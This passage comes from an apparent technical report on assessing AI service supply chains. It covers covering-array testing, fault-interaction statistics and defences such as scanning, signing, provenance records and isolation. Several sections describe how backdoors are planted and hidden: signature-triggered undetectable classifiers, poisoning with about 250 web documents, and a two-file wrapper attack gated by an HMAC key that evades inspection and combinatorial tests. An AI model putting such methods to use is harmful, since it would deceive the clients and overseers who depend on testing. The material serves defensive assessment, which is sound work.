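A standard construction covers up to 20 components in 28 tests. It starts with the 16 tests for five components and replaces each component with a group of up to four that all use the same version number in each test. These 16 tests cover every pair of versions for components in different groups. Components in the same group appear only with equal version numbers, so 12 more tests cover the unequal pairs. At an hour each, the 28 tests take a little over a day.

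There are 220 ways to choose three components and 64 combinations of variants for each choice, which makes 14,080 triples. Each test covers 220 of them, so at least 64 tests are needed. The real minimum for 12 components is again higher, but 256 tests are enough and take less than 11 days.

The case for stopping at pairs or triples comes mainly from researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), who studied how many factors had to coincide to cause real failures. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo brought the results together in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004). The table shows, for four kinds of software, the share of failures triggered by the stated number of factors or fewer.

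| Software | One | Two | Three | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA database | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Each of these failures depended on six factors or fewer. A test set that covers every pair of factor values would have included the conditions for 70% to 97% of the failures, and one that covers every triple would have included the conditions for 89% to 99%.

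These figures describe conventional software from two decades ago or more, and nobody has shown that machine-learning systems follow the same pattern. They also cover only faults already found, so they may miss faults with rarer causes. A factor in these studies could be an input or a setting as well as a version, so a team that varied only the versions would miss some of the faults counted here.

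Some faults described earlier fit the pattern. WhatsApp's shielded machine started with an altered file because of two factors, a configuration line and a build tool that ignored it. Anthropic's error in choosing tokens depended on the batch size and the model configuration. To find either fault, testers would have needed the right combination, but they would also have had to alter a file in the first case and look closely enough at the tokens in the second.

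A team should also list which components don't work together before it generates the tests. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, AI systems have many connections that no installation tool checks. An adapter, a small file of extra weights that adjusts a model, works properly only with the exact model it was trained for. If a covering array pairs it with another model, the system may still run but give slightly worse answers, and the team could waste hours testing a variant that nobody should use.

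### Why an attacker can defeat a covering array

A covering array works when faults depend on only a few factors, but an attacker can choose how many factors a fault depends on. For example, an attacker could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in code or a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The trigger could be one exact version of each of the 12 components. If the attacker picks that combination at random, a set of 28 tests has about a one in 600,000 chance of including it.

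A backdoor that activates only in certain variants of a system can harm a victim only if the victim runs one of them. A company that tests the variant it deploys will therefore meet that condition without having to know what it is, which is a good reason to spend most of the assessment on that variant. However, the test can still miss a backdoor that also requires a particular date, customer name or phrase in the input.

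Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and its trigger is a sequence of six. The number of possible triggers is

50,000⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁸.

A team that tried a billion of these inputs every second would need about 500 billion years to try them all. A team that has the model's weights can instead measure which small changes to an input push the model towards suspicious answers, and keep changing it in that direction. This finds some backdoors, but cryptographers have proved that others can resist every practical method.

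#### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir published the proof in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). They imagine a client who pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "reject". The company is dishonest and wants to be able to change the classifier's decision on any application it chooses.

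In the first construction, the client can send inputs to the model but cannot look inside it. The company trains a model normally, then adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The check treats some small details of the input as a message and others as its signature. The model gives the answer the company wants if the signature is valid, and its normal answer otherwise. The company can put a valid signature in any application by adjusting these details, which leaves the application looking almost the same.

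A tester without the key cannot produce a valid signature, and so cannot find a single input on which the honest and the backdoored model differ. More exactly, let *T* be any test that runs in a practical amount of time and ends in "honest" or "backdoored". Then

| Pr[*T* gives "backdoored" for the backdoored model] − Pr[*T* gives "backdoored" for the honest model] |

is negligible, which means that it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or any other fixed power of 1/*n* as the length *n* of the secret key grows. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. Almost everyone who uses the internet already relies on that assumption.

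The second construction is more surprising, because the client receives the complete model and the training data and still cannot detect the backdoor. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple method in which the trainer picks many random waves and the model learns how much weight to give each one. The dishonest company follows the method but picks the waves from a rigged source that looks random. Telling the rigged waves from random ones would require solving a problem, related to the mathematics of lattices, that cryptographers believe is too hard for any practical computer. The researchers proved a similar result for a simple neural network, under a different assumption.

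Neither result shows that every backdoor is undetectable. The first construction works for any classifier, but it adds signature-checking machinery that someone inspecting the model's internals might notice. That person could not detect the second, but the proof covers only simple models, not large language models such as the one that summarises WhatsApp messages.

The first result matters more for an assessment because it means no practical number of test inputs can rule out a backdoor of this kind.

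#### How few poisoned documents are enough

An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling the training, because developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, where anyone can publish a page. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic and other institutions tested how many poisoned pages an attacker would need.

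The researchers trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a piece of ordinary text, then a short trigger tag, then a few hundred random tokens. The aim was for the model to write gibberish whenever the tag appeared and behave normally otherwise.

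The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of its training text. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison.

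Inspecting a sample of the training data would offer little protection. If the largest model's 260 billion tokens came in documents of 1,000 tokens each, there would be 260 million documents. Someone who read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

The researchers chose gibberish because it is harmless and easy to measure, and they knew the trigger when they tested for the backdoor. Their main experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model something subtler, such as writing insecure code for one company, or that the backdoor would survive all the later training a commercial model receives.

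#### Two files that are harmful only together

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) describes an attack that is split between two text files and leaves the model untouched. One file is a wrapper, a script that puts the user's question into a template, sends it to the model and tidies up the answer. The other contains the wrapper's settings. Developers often download both files along with a model and check them less carefully than the weights.

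The attacker hides a marker in the wrapper and stores two hashes in the settings file. One is a hash of the marker that requires a secret key *k* to compute, and the other is a hash of the wrapper's own text. When the system runs, the wrapper computes both again. It changes the model's answer only if

HMAC*ₖ*(marker) = first stored hash, and SHA-256(wrapper) = second stored hash.

HMAC and SHA-256 are standard methods of computing hashes, HMAC with a key and SHA-256 without one. In the experiment, the change was visible and harmless, such as extra text in front of the answer. If a developer edits the wrapper's code, the second hash no longer matches and the backdoor stops working.

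The team compared a clean settings file and wrapper file with three attacks: one in the settings alone, one in the wrapper alone, and one that needed both. The tests covered 15 systems, which used open and closed models and handled text or images. All three attacks worked. The single-file attacks were easy to spot, but inspecting either file of the third by itself would not have shown what the two did together.

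A covering array of strength 2 would put the two files into the same test, but it would still miss the attack because the secret key is in neither file. Without the key, the first condition fails and the answer stays normal. The key is also the attack's main weakness, because the attacker has to get it onto the victim's machine. A programmer who read the wrapper carefully might also ask why a script for formatting answers needs to check hashes first.

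### What other protections prove

Since testing cannot rule out a planted backdoor, companies use other measures to make one less likely or less harmful. Each measure supports a different claim.

| Measure | What it proves when it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer permitted variants | The system runs only combinations on a short list | Whether those combinations are safe |
| Scanning | The scanner's rules match nothing in the file | New kinds of attack; behaviour learned in training |
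| Signing | Someone with a particular key approved this exact file | Whether the signer was honest, careful and still in control of the key |
| Provenance record | A named party has stated how it made the file, and from what | Whether the statement is true and the ingredients were clean |
| Reproducible build | This source code produces this exact program | Whether the source code is safe |
| Isolation at run time | The component cannot reach whatever the barrier blocks | Harm through the channels that the component needs for its work |

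Reducing the number of variants makes every other measure easier. If the company in the example keeps nine of its 12 components at a single version and allows four versions of each of the other three, only 64 variants remain, and a team can test them all in under three days. The company then has to update the nine single-version components deliberately when somebody finds a fault in them.

#### Scanning code and model files

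A scanner like the one Meta runs on its third-party software compares components with a public list of known faults, so it cannot find a backdoor that nobody has reported. Bakos Lang and colleagues looked for outdated dependencies, but wrote that the risk "from hidden backdoors in dependency code, has not been considered in depth". Their 115 person-days of work therefore provide almost no evidence about such backdoors, though with thousands of packages to read, they would have found it hard to do much better.

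Other scanners search for hidden programs in model files, including pickle files, which Hess and colleagues found throughout WhatsApp's model servers. Most look for patterns from known attacks. The main example in Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, is a fault in Keras, a popular machine-learning library, that became public in early 2025. It let an attacker run code through a file format that people considered safe, even with the library's "safe mode" on. Hugging Face added a scanning rule for it, but weeks later other scanners on the same site still missed the attack.

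The team instead built a tool that monitors what a model does to the computer. While loading or answering a question, a model normally needs to do only a few things, such as reading its own files. The tool has a list of these expected actions and raises an alarm if the model does anything else, such as starting another program. The team tested it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, 31 demonstration attacks and 334 models from an earlier study, and reported no missed attacks and no false alarms.

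Thirty-one attacks are a small sample. If they were independent and typical, a tool that misses 9% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all. But the attacks came from only about ten underlying weaknesses, and with ten independent cases, a tool that misses 26% would have the same chance. The absence of false alarms on almost 78,000 models is stronger evidence, and it matters because security staff soon ignore a tool that keeps raising false alarms.

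Digregorio and colleagues exclude poisoned models from the attacks they try to detect. A model that writes a misleading summary when its input contains a trigger does nothing unusual to the computer, so their tool would have nothing to flag.

#### Signatures and provenance records

A signature lets a company confirm that nobody has changed a file since the signer approved it. This stops an attacker who swaps the file on a download site, but not one who tampers with it before it is signed. In 2020, attackers infected an update from the software company SolarWinds, which then signed it. A dishonest publisher could also sign both files in Arif and colleagues' attack, and both signatures would be valid.

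A provenance record adds information about how the file was made. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign statements about a model's training data, code, software environment and scan results, and tie each statement to the hash of the finished file. Before a company could use the model, an automatic gate would check the statements and then admit the model, block it or set it aside for a person to examine. A developer could then no longer pass off one model's records as another's.

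The proposal is a position paper without experimental results, and Tan and colleagues accept that checking a file's integrity cannot rule out a backdoor. An outsider can sometimes check a provenance record for ordinary software by repeating the steps, but Cesarano and Monperrus explain why this fails for trained weights. Two runs of the same training on the same machines produce different weights, partly because of the small rounding differences described earlier. If an outsider repeats the training and gets a different hash, that doesn't show the record is false. An attacker who controls the training machines could therefore produce a backdoored model with a valid record.

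One suggestion is to divide the work into steps. Preparing the data and compressing the finished model can give the same result every time, so outsiders can repeat those steps and compare hashes. Only the training would then depend on trust. This is an improvement, but training is also where the second construction by Goldwasser and her co-authors hides its backdoor, because it changes only the random numbers.

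#### Rebuilding the program from its source

In a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same program, bit for bit. Hess and colleagues reported that the WhatsApp service did not have reproducible builds, so an insider could have added something to the machine images that was not in the source code.

The team advised Meta to publish as much source code as possible even before the builds were reproducible, because the code would help researchers understand what the images were supposed to do. Meta could then make individual components reproducible and work towards the whole image.

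According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, Meta intended to release the machine and container images to the public but to show the model and prompts only to reviewers who signed a confidentiality agreement. Everyone else would see only hashes of the model and prompts. The team considered whether Meta could make the system misbehave in response to a trigger word, and judged that the attack would not work because any change to the software or weights would show up in the recorded hashes. That reasoning only covers changes made after Meta recorded the hashes, which would still match if the weights already contained a backdoor.

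#### Limiting what a bad component can do

Isolation is useful even when nobody knows which component is malicious. WhatsApp's shielded machines were supposed to reach the network only through one controlled channel, so that a backdoored library inside could read messages but would have no other way to send them out. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the host could give a machine extra network interfaces, which the machine would switch on automatically and malicious code could have used to send data out. The team rated this medium severity, one of its three most serious findings, and Meta had blocked the extra interfaces by 10 April 2025.

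A team therefore has to test this isolation from the inside, as it would for a staging environment. This is much easier than searching for backdoors, because the testers do not need to guess a trigger.

Isolation cannot block the component's normal output. A summariser has to write summaries, so a backdoored one could leave out an important message or invent one. That risk may be acceptable for a service that only writes text for a person to read. If the model's output can start a payment, the company needs a separate check, such as a limit on the amount or approval by a person.

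If a company can adopt only some of these measures, isolation and a short list of permitted variants are probably the best place to start, because they help against both accidents and attackers. Signatures come next because they take little work and stop simple substitutions. Provenance records and reproducible builds take more work and depend partly on suppliers, but they make it much harder to add something to a program unnoticed.

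### Spending a small budget

A team with little time can start by ranking components by privilege and exposure. Privilege is what a component could read or change if it were malicious. Exposure is how easily an outsider could influence it, by sending it input or by altering it before it reaches the company.

The ranking should depend on what a component can do, not what it is for. In most programs, a library can do anything the surrounding program can, so a library that only formats dates may be able to read every message if it runs inside the model server. Moving it into an isolated process would lower its rank and might be quicker than reading its code.

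The table ranks some components of an imaginary service that summarises messages and can send email. Each rank comes from multiplying the component's scores, which are rough judgements from 1 to 3.

| Component | Privilege | Exposure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email tool from a small outside developer | 3: reads text and sends it out | 3: updates itself; receives text from the model | 9 |
| Model server and all the libraries inside it | 3: reads every message | 3: many authors; handles strangers' text | 9 |
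| Model weights from a public site | 2: read every message but can act only through their output | 3: unknown training data; handle strangers' text | 6 |
| Graphics driver | 3: controls the memory that holds the messages | 1: one large supplier; signed updates | 3 |
| Program that draws usage charts | 1: sees only totals | 2: many authors | 2 |

Suppose the service has 12 components and the team has 80 hours. The team might spend 8 hours on the version record and the ranking, then 48 on the deployed variant, starting with the email tool and the model server. In that time the testers can try to send data out from inside each isolated part, replace signed files to see whether the system rejects them, and attack the model with planted instructions. They can also read the code that connects the highest-ranked components, where a pair of files like Arif and colleagues' would have to come together.

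Another 16 hours can go to likely upgrades, at one hour of mostly automatic tests for each variant. The team upgrades each of the 12 components alone to its next version, then all of them together. With the deployed variant, these 13 tests cover every pair of current and next versions. The deployed variant contains every pair of current versions, the single upgrades contain every mixed pair, and the last test contains every pair of next versions. A covering array can do the same with seven tests, but the single upgrades show immediately which component caused a problem.

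The other three hours can go to combinations that suppliers usually release together, such as a new driver with a new model server. That leaves eight hours to investigate anything odd.

If the client halves the budget, the team should first drop tests of upgrades to the lowest-ranked components. The company can postpone an untested upgrade, but the deployed variant is already processing users' messages.
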